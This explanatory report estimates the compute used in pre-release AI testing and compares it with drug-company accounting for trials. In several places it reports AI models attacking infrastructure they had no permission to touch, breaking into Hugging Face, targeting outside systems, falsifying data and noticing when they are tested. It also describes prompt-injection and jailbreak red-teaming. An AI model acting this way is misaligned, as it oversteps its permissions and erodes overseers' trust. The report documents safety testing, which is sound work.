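# Does the computing power used to test AI models before release count as safety spending or as a product cost?

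## What is tested before an AI model is released, and why does the label matter?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, on the same sort of chips used to train the models and answer customers' requests. Developers call all of this processing capacity "compute", whether they measure it in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or money. Some tests look for ways a model could cause serious harm, while others check that it works as a customer would expect. Many do both, so it is unclear whether the compute they use counts as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of making a product fit to sell.

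A pre-deployment evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour before release. Typically the model works through hundreds or thousands of tasks, and a person, a program or a second model grades the results. Producing the answers takes compute, and grading them often does too. Red-teaming is less structured. People or other models deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, so that the developer finds weaknesses before anyone else does. A test is a release gate if its result can stop, delay or restrict a release. Many tests only produce a score for a table, with no rule tying the release to that score.

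### From checkpoint to release

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers most of the process from that model's training to its release on 3 September 2026.

While a model trains, engineers save copies of it, called checkpoints. Testers usually work on more than one. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also received a "helpful-only" version, without the usual refusals in that field, because refusals hide what a model can do. On sixty multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, Astra scored 63 percent, below OpenAI's warning line of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct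 answer, the score was 90 percent.

The first tests Astra had to pass were for use inside OpenAI. After the company concluded that the model might be exceptionally good at cyberattacks, it required Astra models to pass what it calls blocking alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before employees could use them widely as coding agents. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards.

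OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets written rules for release, based on two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and stayed below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI then described its safeguards in an internal report, its Safety Advisory Group (a panel of company leaders) made a recommendation, and senior management judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. A board committee oversees such decisions, but management can reject the panel's recommendations, so the people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient also run the business seeking to release the model.

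OpenAI released Astra with extra restrictions on cyber use. It held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A bad test result doesn't always stop a release, though. OpenAI's tests showed that monitors could detect misbehaviour less reliably from the earlier Astra's written reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing its better results on alignment, and promised not to accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

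### Six kinds of run

The runs behind a release have quite different aims, and the case for calling them safety work differs with the aim. Six kinds are worth keeping apart:

- (a) general ability benchmarks, which score how well a model does useful work;
- (b) regression tests, which check that a new version still refuses what it should, answers what it should and gets its facts right;
- (c) dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help with serious harm, for example in biology or cyberattack;
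- (d) tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that neither developer nor user wanted;
- (e) red-teaming against attacks that would steal a customer's data;
- (f) training an automated attacker, whose findings then go into training the product.

HealthBench, a public set of tests of health conversations, is an example of a general benchmark. Astra scored 64.7 on the version for clinicians, after a correction for the length of its answers, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital choosing between models would want to know this. A poor HealthBench score would not trip a Preparedness threshold, because those thresholds concern other things. OpenAI still applies the word "safety" to this benchmark, describing it as an evaluation of "health performance and safety".

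Regression tests take their name from software engineering, where a regression is a fault in a new version of something that used to work. For Astra, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to trick earlier GPT models into giving harmful help with biology, violence or cyberattack. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used to generate Astra's training data, which reduces the chance that Astra passed only because it had seen similar attacks in training. OpenAI also tested whether Astra refused harmless requests, and replayed conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors.

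The virology test is clearly a dangerous-capability evaluation. It has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, each followed by four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its warning line at 31 percent, roughly the 80th-percentile expert's score, and Astra scored 55.8 percent. A high multiple-choice score does not show that a model could help someone make a working weapon, and OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology partly as a precaution, since laboratory studies with real novices might still change that classification. The cyber tests were closer to real attacks. Specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and no hints, and after 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed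 another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

Some tests in this group measure abilities that don't look dangerous. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could speed up AI research included MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning competition problems. The same score could also be used to advertise a coding assistant.

OpenAI built a honeypot to test for misaligned behaviour. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string, and placed a second copy of the string in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI created the test in response to an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company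 that hosts AI models, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems.

Outside testers reported less reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra into simulated cyber challenges where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went after outside targets, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. More explicit instructions to stay off the internet cut this to 2 runs in 500. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in over 40 percent of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence either way. Tests of kind (d) may therefore use a lot of compute without settling the question, which is a reason to be careful about treating the amount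 spent as a measure of safety.

Red-teaming against data theft mostly concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for a customer. If the agent follows the instruction, it might send the customer's documents to a stranger. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tried 1,810 of them on Astra. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other developers run similar tests. Anthropic included prompt injection in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. A company considering giving an agent access to its email would look at these figures before almost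 any others.

The automated attacker differs from the other tests because it is as much training as testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defender models. GPT-Red earned reward for successful attacks, and the defenders earned reward for resisting them and still finishing their task, so GPT-Red had to find new attacks as the defenders improved. In one comparison on attack scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent and human red-teamers in 13 percent. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and continued the method with Astra, whose rate of resisting hidden instructions in OpenAI's own tests rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. OpenAI does not sell GPT-Red itself, but customers get a model trained against it.

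### Gates before training and internal use

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues against the earlier view that release is the natural point to test a model. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can do harm before anyone buys it: thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it may act against its developer's wishes while working inside the company. METR therefore wanted developers to keep testing before release, but also to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest.

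Developers' rules had already begun to cover more than testing before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of twelve such policies, describes evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, applies to internal deployment in some cases.

OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed, during limited internal use, in ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations before restoring any access. In August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives reward for good results. OpenAI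 kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about how the model would behave.

OpenAI then proposed making this a rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not internal or external deployment. Among other measures, developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and stop work if the rate reaches a set level. By 18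 November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, along with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released to the public. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI asked for industry-wide limits under which developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems.

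These earlier checks make it harder to classify the computing power as safety spending or a product cost. Some of the work doesn't test the product. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its own research systems, which customers will never use, to test whether those systems can contain them. The small training runs in August are hard to classify for a different reason, because they produced evidence about safety and were also a step towards the large run that OpenAI wanted to resume.

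### Why the label matters

The label matters because developers' pledges and outsiders' ratings often use a safety compute share, which is the compute that someone has classed as safety work divided by a stated total. The total may be all R&D compute, which is used to develop models rather than serve customers. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent and Anthropic's figure of 6 percent are both shares of this kind, and they can rise because the work changed or because the definition changed.

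Suppose a developer puts 3 percent of its R&D compute into alignment research and another 5 percent into testing before release. Its safety share is 3 percent if testing counts as a product cost and 8 percent if it counts as safety work, even though the developer uses the compute the same way in both cases.

A narrow definition of safety spending can also mislead. A developer that counts all its testing as product cost would get no credit for running the virology questions, even though they don't make the model more useful to ordinary customers and may well lead to restrictions on its sale.

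OpenAI trained GPT-Red on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs (the stage that follows a model's initial training) and described this as compute "dedicated purely for improving safety". OpenAI found that the resulting model's ordinary abilities were unaffected, which gives "purely" some support, since the run seems to have improved only robustness. But businesses also need robustness against prompt injection before they give an agent access to their files, and OpenAI sells agents to businesses. Whether the run belongs in OpenAI's safety share depends on whether the definition is based on what the training improved or on its commercial use.

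## How much compute does testing before release use?

Most evaluations, unlike GPT-Red, don't involve training a new model, so their compute depends mainly on how much text the tested model reads and writes. Developers charge customers for this text by the million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so outsiders can estimate an evaluation's cost from the price lists.

### The cost of one evaluation

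For most tests, the formula is:

cost = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token) + grading

Models rarely perform the same way twice, so testers give them several attempts at each task. An attempt that requires only a chat reply may use a couple of thousand tokens, while one in which an agent attacks a simulated network can use a hundred million.

List prices can overstate what a long test costs. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. But an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and OpenAI charges 90 percent less for input it has already processed and stored (storing new input costs 25 percent extra). Over a long run, most of the tokens can be billed at this discount. One estimate put a single 100-million-token attempt by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500.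 Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate charges every token at the output price, so it is the most the attempt could have cost.

One example is "The Last Ones", an agent task from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. A 100-million-token attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

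Suppose a developer runs twenty tasks like this on Astra, and 95 percent of the tokens are reread input at $1 per million, 4 percent are new input at $12.50 and 1 percent are output at $50. The average price is then $1.95 per million tokens. A program can check whether each attack worked at almost no cost, but the developer also has GPT-5.6 Sol read the four million tokens of new input from each run to look for cheating. At Sol's input price of $4 per million, that adds $16 a run.

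| Item | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks × attempts | 20 × 10 | 200 runs |
| Tokens per attempt | 100 million | 20 billion tokens |
| Average price | $1.95 per million | $39,000 |
| Grading | $16 per run | $3,200 |
| Total | | $42,200 |

The split between kinds of token is a guess, and charging every token at the output price would raise the estimate from $39,000 to $1 million. But the guessed split gives $195 per run, a little over twice what AISI paid for the older Claude models, which seems about right for a newer, more expensive model.

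### What multiplies the bill

The amount of compute used in testing depends most on the length of the tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compares how long tasks take skilled people with how many tokens agents need to solve them. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At the price in the example, one attempt using a billion tokens would cost $1,950, and all 200 runs would cost $390,000 before grading.

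Testers could save money by stopping the agent early, but then they may miss what it can do. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. A model could therefore look safely below a danger threshold because the tester set the token limit too low. Extra compute doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, the health benchmark OpenAI also ran on Astra, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

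Reasoning effort, meaning how much a model thinks before it answers, has a similar effect on shorter tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported in April that running its Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $1,000 with reasoning off and $4,800 at the maximum setting. Developers may also need results at several settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports performance as a curve across effort levels, which takes a set of runs at each level.

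Testing more versions of a model also takes more compute. A developer that tests an early checkpoint, a near-final model and a helpful-only copy runs the same evaluation three times. Pythia, a family of 16 small research models with 154 checkpoints each, is an extreme case. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a finding that evaluating all of a model's checkpoints can cost more than its initial training. That is very unlikely for a large commercial model, which costs far more to train and wouldn't go through the full set of tests at every checkpoint.

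Some testers also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. This takes compute for both the extra training and another round of tests. Skipping this kind of work saves compute but can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities in its July comparison, and said that it had probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

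Fixing problems also leads to more testing. Before the release of GPT-5.6, AISI looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) over several rounds, and OpenAI tried to reproduce and block each one AISI reported. The successful attacks then become regression tests for later models. For Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming in addition to these tests, so the number of tests is likely to grow with each release.

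The formula needs another term for tests of whether a model can do AI research, because the tasks themselves use chips. In PostTrainBench Lite, one of the tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6, an agent gets five hours on an H100 (a widely used AI chip) to improve a small model. The twelve tasks take up to 60 chip-hours in total, which costs at most $150 at the rate Hugging Face uses, $2.50 an hour. One pass through the 75 competitions in the original MLE-Bench took 1,800 hours on a cheaper chip and cost about $5,500, including the model's tokens.

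Suppose the developer in the worked example tests three versions of the model and repeats every test after each of two rounds of fixes. That makes nine passes, and the total rises from $42,200 to about $380,000.

### What testers have reported

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) gives costs for individual runs. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a security company that worked on the study, let agents take up to 1,000 turns. Its easier challenges averaged under $1 per run, most of the hard ones cost up to $20, and a few came close to $100. AISI says the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. Each doubling of the token budget also adds about the same amount to the success rate, so further gains get more expensive.

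Commercial coding tests cost a similar amount. In September, Artificial Analysis put the cost of running Astra on its Coding Agent Index at $7.09 per task, with the model set to maximum effort.

Running a whole benchmark costs thousands of dollars. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs to test nine models on nine benchmarks. Doing each run eight times to measure how reliable the agents are would cost about $320,000.

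Running PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce twenty research papers, cost roughly $9,500 for one agent, including $1,320 for grading. The grading was done by a small model at $66 per paper; using a stronger model would have cost about $830 per paper, more than twice the cost of the agent's attempt.

Testers can often use less compute and get similar results. On benchmarks made of fixed questions, researchers have used 100 to 200 times less compute and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the largest reductions so far are between 2 and 3.5 times.

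Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On one set of web-browsing tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40 percent, while another that cost $171 scored 42 percent. Such differences come largely from the software around the model. If a developer reported its testing compute as evidence of care, an inefficient setup would make the developer look more careful.

All of these figures come from public benchmarks or from people testing models that someone else made. OpenAI is the only large developer known to have given a compute figure for its own red-teaming. It used over 700,000 "A100-equivalent" GPU-hours to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The A100 is an older AI chip, and about 970 of them would have to run nonstop for a month to supply that many hours. At $2.50 an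 hour, the search would have cost $1.75 million. That rate is probably too high for an A100, since it is the rate for the faster H100.

OpenAI's figure covers only this automated search, which combined several methods, including reinforcement learning. It leaves out the dangerous-capability evaluations and the tests for misaligned behaviour. It also leaves out the work of four private red-teaming organisations that attacked the system for more than a month. Their attacks presumably ran on OpenAI's chips, since OpenAI gave them a special connection to the model.

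The best jailbreak found in the 700,000 GPU-hour search barely reduced the model's ability at cyberattack tasks. With blocking switched off, the model scored 83.0 percent with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. OpenAI's safeguards had already cut the attack's success rate to 10 percent, and further fixes cut it to zero. But a few skilled testers at AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

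### When the test needs its own training run

The formula doesn't work for GPT-Red, because most of the compute is used before the first test. GPT-Red trained together with the models defending against it, a method called self-play, and all of them used compute on practice attacks in made-up settings, where the attacker could control a banner on a web page, for example, or the body of an email. OpenAI gives no figure for this compute beyond the comparison with its largest post-training runs.

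Before GPT-Red, OpenAI had spent about six months training a series of attackers, each with more compute than the last, and had used them in every production model since GPT-5.3. If defenders keep improving, the attackers have to improve too, so spending on attackers could grow as fast as spending on the models themselves.

Running a trained attacker takes less compute than training it. In August 2026, OpenAI added results to the GPT-5.6 system card showing how often GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against the finished models. The formula of attempts multiplied by tokens and price fits those runs well enough. But there's no obvious way to say how much of GPT-Red's training compute belongs to the testing of any one release, because GPT-Red produced training data for GPT-5.6 before serving as a test of it, and OpenAI may use it on later models too.

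### Negligible or material?

Any figure for the compute used in testing before release has to be an estimate. OpenAI has published no total, and Anthropic and Google don't appear to have done so either, though one of their many system cards could contain one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but none of these breakdowns has a separate line for testing.

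Claudia Wilson of the Center for AI Policy made an early estimate while arguing that Congress could require safety tests without slowing innovation. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) put the cost of a good set of pre-deployment evaluations at around $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. Wilson called this "back-of-the-napkin math" and expected the percentage to fall as training became more expensive. The estimate predates tests that give agents a hundred million tokens per attempt. It also compares testing with a single training run, though a developer's R&D compute includes many experiments and failed runs as well.

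A newer comparison uses Anthropic's R&D compute for 2025, which Epoch estimates at $4.1 billion from press reports. Suppose a developer of that size ran ten sets of tests like the worked example, covering areas such as biology, cyberattacks and AI research, and ran each set nine times. It would pay $3.8 million, or about 0.09 percent of the R&D compute total. That is probably an overestimate, because list prices include a profit. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours would be at most 0.04 percent of the same R&D total. Several big releases a year would multiply these percentages, but they would still be small.

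Testing would take a larger share of a small developer's compute spending, because a test costs about the same whoever runs it. Epoch puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, and $3.8 million of testing would be 2.7 percent of that. The share would be lower if the models tested were cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long cyber run cost $46 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, about half the cost on the Claude models.

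So the cost of running tests on an existing model looks negligible for the largest developers, even if the estimate is off by a factor of five. Longer tasks may change this, since tests that take a person weeks will need billions of tokens per attempt, but falling prices would push the cost down.

Of the testing described here, only training an attacker could be a material expense. If a run like GPT-Red's cost $40 million (a made-up figure), it would take up about 1 percent of an R&D budget the size of Anthropic's and cost more than ten times as much as all the tests in the example combined. Whether the compute is labeled safety spending or a product cost therefore matters much more for these training runs than for the evaluations most people think of as safety testing. A developer with Anthropic's 2025 budget that claimed to spend 5 percent of its R&D compute on testing would be claiming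 about $205 million. Ordinary evaluations would account for very little of that, so most of it would have to be attacker training or other work the developer counted as testing.

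## How do drug companies account for the trials and tests a medicine must pass?

Drug companies also run tests that can keep a product off the market, and they record the cost of those tests under long-settled accounting rules. The American rules on research and development (R&D) costs date from 1974 and have changed little since, according to KPMG's handbook *Research and development* (2025), which quotes the current text.

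Companies report R&D under one set of rules for investors and another for government statistics. In the accounts that show investors a company's yearly results, R&D falls under Topic 730 of the US accounting rules (US GAAP) or IAS 38 of the international standards used in many other countries. To measure how much R&D a country does, statistics offices survey companies using definitions from the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The manual is published by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which still lists that edition as current.

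A company "expenses" a cost when it deducts the whole amount from its profit in the year it incurs the cost. It "capitalises" a cost when it records the cost as an asset and spreads it over later years.

| Step | US financial accounts | R&D statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | R&D expense | R&D |
| Trial phases 1 to 3 | R&D expense | R&D, by convention |
| Validating a production machine | Part of the machine's cost | Usually not R&D |
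| Batch-release testing | Inventory cost, then cost of sales | Not R&D |
| Studies after approval | R&D if they support a new approval, otherwise often a selling or administrative cost | R&D only if they bring a further advance |

### From animal tests to phase 3

A company with a promising new painkiller first tests the compound on cells and animals to find out whether it is poisonous, and at what dose. The company expenses this work as R&D because Topic 730 covers both laboratory research aimed at new knowledge and testing to evaluate a possible product. If the company pays a contract laboratory to run the tests, the fee is also an R&D expense.

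Animal tests fit the Frascati Manual's general definition of R&D, which requires work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic and reproducible, although the manual has no special rule for them. Whether a test counts as R&D can depend on its purpose. In one of the manual's medical examples, a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is R&D, while routine blood tests at a check-up are not, even if the laboratory processes the samples in the same way.

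Companies then test the drug on people. A phase 1 trial usually gives it to between 20 and 80 healthy volunteers to find a safe range of doses and see how the body absorbs it, according to HTA Glossary's *Phase I, II, III, or IV study*. A phase 2 trial has 100 to 300 participants and examines whether the drug works and what adverse reactions it causes. A phase 3 trial examines both again in a larger group. PPRI's *Clinical trial*, another glossary entry, says that nobody can draw clear distinctions between the phases.

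US companies expense all three phases of clinical trials as R&D, however confident they are of approval. PwC's *US GAAP—Issues and solutions for pharmaceutical and life sciences* (2024) gives the example of an HIV vaccine late in phase 3. The company can't capitalise the cost, even though the vaccine resembles drugs it has already developed successfully and management expects regulators to view it favourably. It must also expense the extra work needed to win approval in a second country, even when management considers approval there a formality.

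The international rules are more flexible. Under IAS 38, a company expenses research costs but can capitalise development costs once it meets certain conditions, including technical feasibility and probable future economic benefits. But as Forvis Mazars' *Pharma R&D recent trends and accounting implications* explains, many drug companies believe they can't meet those conditions until a regulator approves the drug, so they expense their trial costs too.

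For R&D statistics, the Frascati Manual allows countries to treat phases 1, 2 and 3 of clinical trials as R&D "by convention", so that their figures are comparable. The convention is useful because phase 3 is somewhat borderline. The manual excludes from R&D the pre-production units that a company builds to obtain technical or legal certification, and a phase 3 trial is somewhat similar, since the company has mostly stopped changing the drug and wants evidence for a regulator. But the company also doesn't know whether the drug will work in a large group of patients, and such uncertainty is central to the manual's definition of R&D.

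Not everything a company does before approval counts as R&D. If there is a long wait after phase 3 and the company spends it preparing its marketing or factory, the manual says this work may not count.

National accounts, which statisticians use to measure a country's economy, now treat R&D spending as capital investment that adds to a stock of knowledge. A phase 3 trial can therefore be an expense in the company's accounts and an investment in the country's. So calling a test an "investment in safety" is a poor guide to how a company should record it.

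### Making the medicine

The company also has to show that its factory can make the painkiller properly. PwC describes a laboratory that needs regulators to validate a new machine, or approve it for use. The laboratory adds the labour, materials and overheads of validation to the cost of the machine, because it can't use the machine without validation. If the machine needs validating again later, the laboratory expenses that cost, much as it would a repair.

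An online version of the same PwC guidance adds that the laboratory should leave out abnormal costs caused by errors, such as wasted material, and that if it can sell the validation batches after the machine is approved, their cost generally goes into inventory (the stock a company holds for sale).

Statistics offices usually leave trial production out of R&D. Under the Frascati Manual, they count it only if it involves full-scale testing followed by further design and engineering. If the tests reveal a problem that requires new research, that research also counts as R&D, even though the product has already moved to the factory.

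A company may start making doses before approval so that it can launch quickly. In PwC's example, a company makes 15,000 doses while it waits for approval, which it expects to get. It can record the doses as an asset if, among other things, it has resolved the main questions about whether the drug is safe and effective. If approval stops looking probable, it has to write the doses down, presumably to nothing, and it can't reverse the write-down even if regulators later approve the drug. The rule for doses is still more generous than the rule for trials, where confidence about approval makes no difference.

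After approval, factory staff test samples from each batch of the painkiller for properties such as identity, strength and purity, and release the batch for sale only if it passes. Topic 730 lists "quality control during commercial production including routine testing of products" among the activities that normally aren't R&D. The testing cost instead becomes part of inventory, which under US rules includes what a company spends, directly or indirectly, to bring an article to its existing condition. When the company sells the batch, the testing cost becomes part of the cost of sales. Statistics offices also exclude routine tests from R&D, even when R&D staff carry them out.

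Drug companies record the trials that decide approval as R&D and batch testing as a production cost. Both can stop a release, since a failed batch never reaches a pharmacy, so the accounting depends on what is being tested. A phase 3 trial tests whether the medicine itself is any good, while a batch test checks whether the factory has made it correctly. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a test's power to delay a model wouldn't be enough to settle how to classify it.

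### Studies after approval

Companies often keep studying a medicine after it goes on sale, in phase 4 trials. Regulators sometimes request these trials while they review the application.

KPMG says that R&D on a drug is generally complete once regulators approve it, and that companies need "significant judgment" to classify work done after that. A study that could lead to another approval is R&D. For example, if the company tests its painkiller as a treatment for arthritis, it classifies the cost as R&D, as PwC does in a similar example. Ongoing compliance work and routine refinements to the existing product may belong with selling and administrative costs.

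A study that opens a new market for the painkiller counts as R&D, but if a regulator requires a study that monitors existing patients for side effects, the company may record it as an administrative cost. Anyone who used R&D spending to measure a company's care for safety would count the study with the larger commercial payoff and could miss the safety study.

The Frascati Manual might class the same studies differently. Under its guidelines, statistics offices should count a phase 4 trial as R&D only if it brings about a further scientific or technological advance. A good study of unexpected side effects could well qualify, since the manual lists investigating deaths to establish the side effects of cancer treatments as an example of R&D. A study that mainly gets doctors used to prescribing the drug probably wouldn't.

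Some phase 4 trials do seem to be marketing. Pena, in *The Value of Phase IV*, an article in the trade magazine PharmaVOICE, reports criticism that companies have run such trials purely for promotion, with little scientific value. The article also describes real uses, such as tracking side effects. Kirk, in *Financial Reporting in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, sees a strong argument that companies should expense spending after launch because it is in substance marketing. He finds no clear-cut answer for costs that arise after a drug is approved in its first major market, because regulators elsewhere may still reject it.

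### Where the money goes

These rules sort costs by whether the work develops something new, whether it belongs to production and whether it creates an asset. None of them has a separate line for safety. Safety affects the accounts in places, as with the doses made before approval, but the rules don't require a company to add up what it spent on safety.

A phase 3 trial records both recovery and side effects in the same patients, and the company pays once for the doctors, clinics and data. There is no natural way to divide the bill between testing whether the drug works and testing whether it is safe, and neither Topic 730 nor the Frascati Manual requires companies to do so.

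The industry also breaks down its own figures by phase. PhRMA (2022), the US trade association for large drug companies, asked its members how they divided their 2021 R&D spending.

| Stage | Spending | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | $15.1 billion | 14.7% |
| Phase 1 | $9.2 billion | 9.0% |
| Phase 2 | $11.8 billion | 11.5% |
| Phase 3 | $29.4 billion | 28.7% |
| Approval | $5.0 billion | 4.9% |
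| Phase 4 | $13.2 billion | 12.9% |
| Uncategorised | $18.6 billion | 18.2% |
| Total | $102.3 billion | 100% |

Phases 1 to 3 account for about 49 percent of the R&D spending PhRMA reports, and phase 4 brings the total for trials to 62 percent. The true shares are probably higher, because some of the uncategorised spending may also have gone to trials. The phase 4 share also depends on how R&D is defined. PhRMA counts $13.2 billion of phase 4 spending as R&D, but a statistics office following the Frascati Manual would have to exclude any of it that produced no further advance.

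### Does half or more of drug R&D go to safety?

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, the physician Max Schons, writing as mxschons (2024), uses drug spending to argue that AI companies spend far too little on testing. He estimates that 50 to 90 percent of drug R&D goes to quality and safety, while AI companies appear to spend only "low single-digit percentages" on comparable work.

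Schons bases the drug figure on a medicine that costs $1 billion to develop. About $330 million of this goes to failed candidates, which companies abandon mostly because they don't work or aren't safe. Preclinical work costs $225 million and clinical trials cost $335 million. Developing the manufacturing process and making the drug cost another $100 million, and Schons seems to attribute $66 million of that to good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for drug factories.

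The total is a reasonable round number, though possibly low. Deloitte's *Be brave, be bold* (2025) put the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $2.23 billion across 20 large companies. Schons himself gives a range from under $1 billion to over $2 billion.

His estimate also includes the cost of capital, meaning the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during the decade or so it takes to develop a drug. Nobody spent this money, but it makes up between a quarter and a half of each category and makes slow stages look more expensive. By his averages, the direct cost of all the trials is about $155 million, less than half of the $335 million he gives for them.

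The main difficulty is that Schons's definition of quality and safety includes testing whether the drug works. He says it is hard to separate the costs when everything is about producing a safe and reliable drug. A rough calculation from his averages for the number and cost of trials puts phase 1 at about $15 million of the $335 million. The halves in the table are guesses, since he doesn't say how much of each category concerns efficacy.

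| What counts as quality and safety | Amount | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, preclinical work, manufacturing quality and failed candidates | $956 million | 96% |
| The same, without failed candidates | $626 million | 63% |
| Half of trials, preclinical work and failures, plus all manufacturing quality | $511 million | 51% |
| Phase 1 trials, half of preclinical work, and manufacturing quality | $193 million | 19% |

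PhRMA's figures support the same conclusion. All trials make up 62 percent of R&D spending, which is within Schons's range. Without phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works, the share falls to 22 percent. Adding all spending before human trials would raise it to 37 percent, but that money also pays for discovering the drug.

Leaving out phases 2 and 3 entirely goes too far, though, because safety is one of the reasons these trials are so large. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient out of every 1,000. A trial of 100 people would probably miss it. The chance of seeing no reactions among *n* patients is (1 − 1/1,000)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3,000. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a company that sees no cases among about 3*N* patients can be 95 percent confident that the reaction is rarer than one in *N*. If 1,000 patients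 were enough to show that the drug works, the other 2,000 in a 3,000-patient trial would be there for safety.

So a fair figure for safety and quality, excluding efficacy, is probably between 20 and 50 percent, which is well below what Schons's headline suggests but far above low single digits.

### What the AI side leaves out

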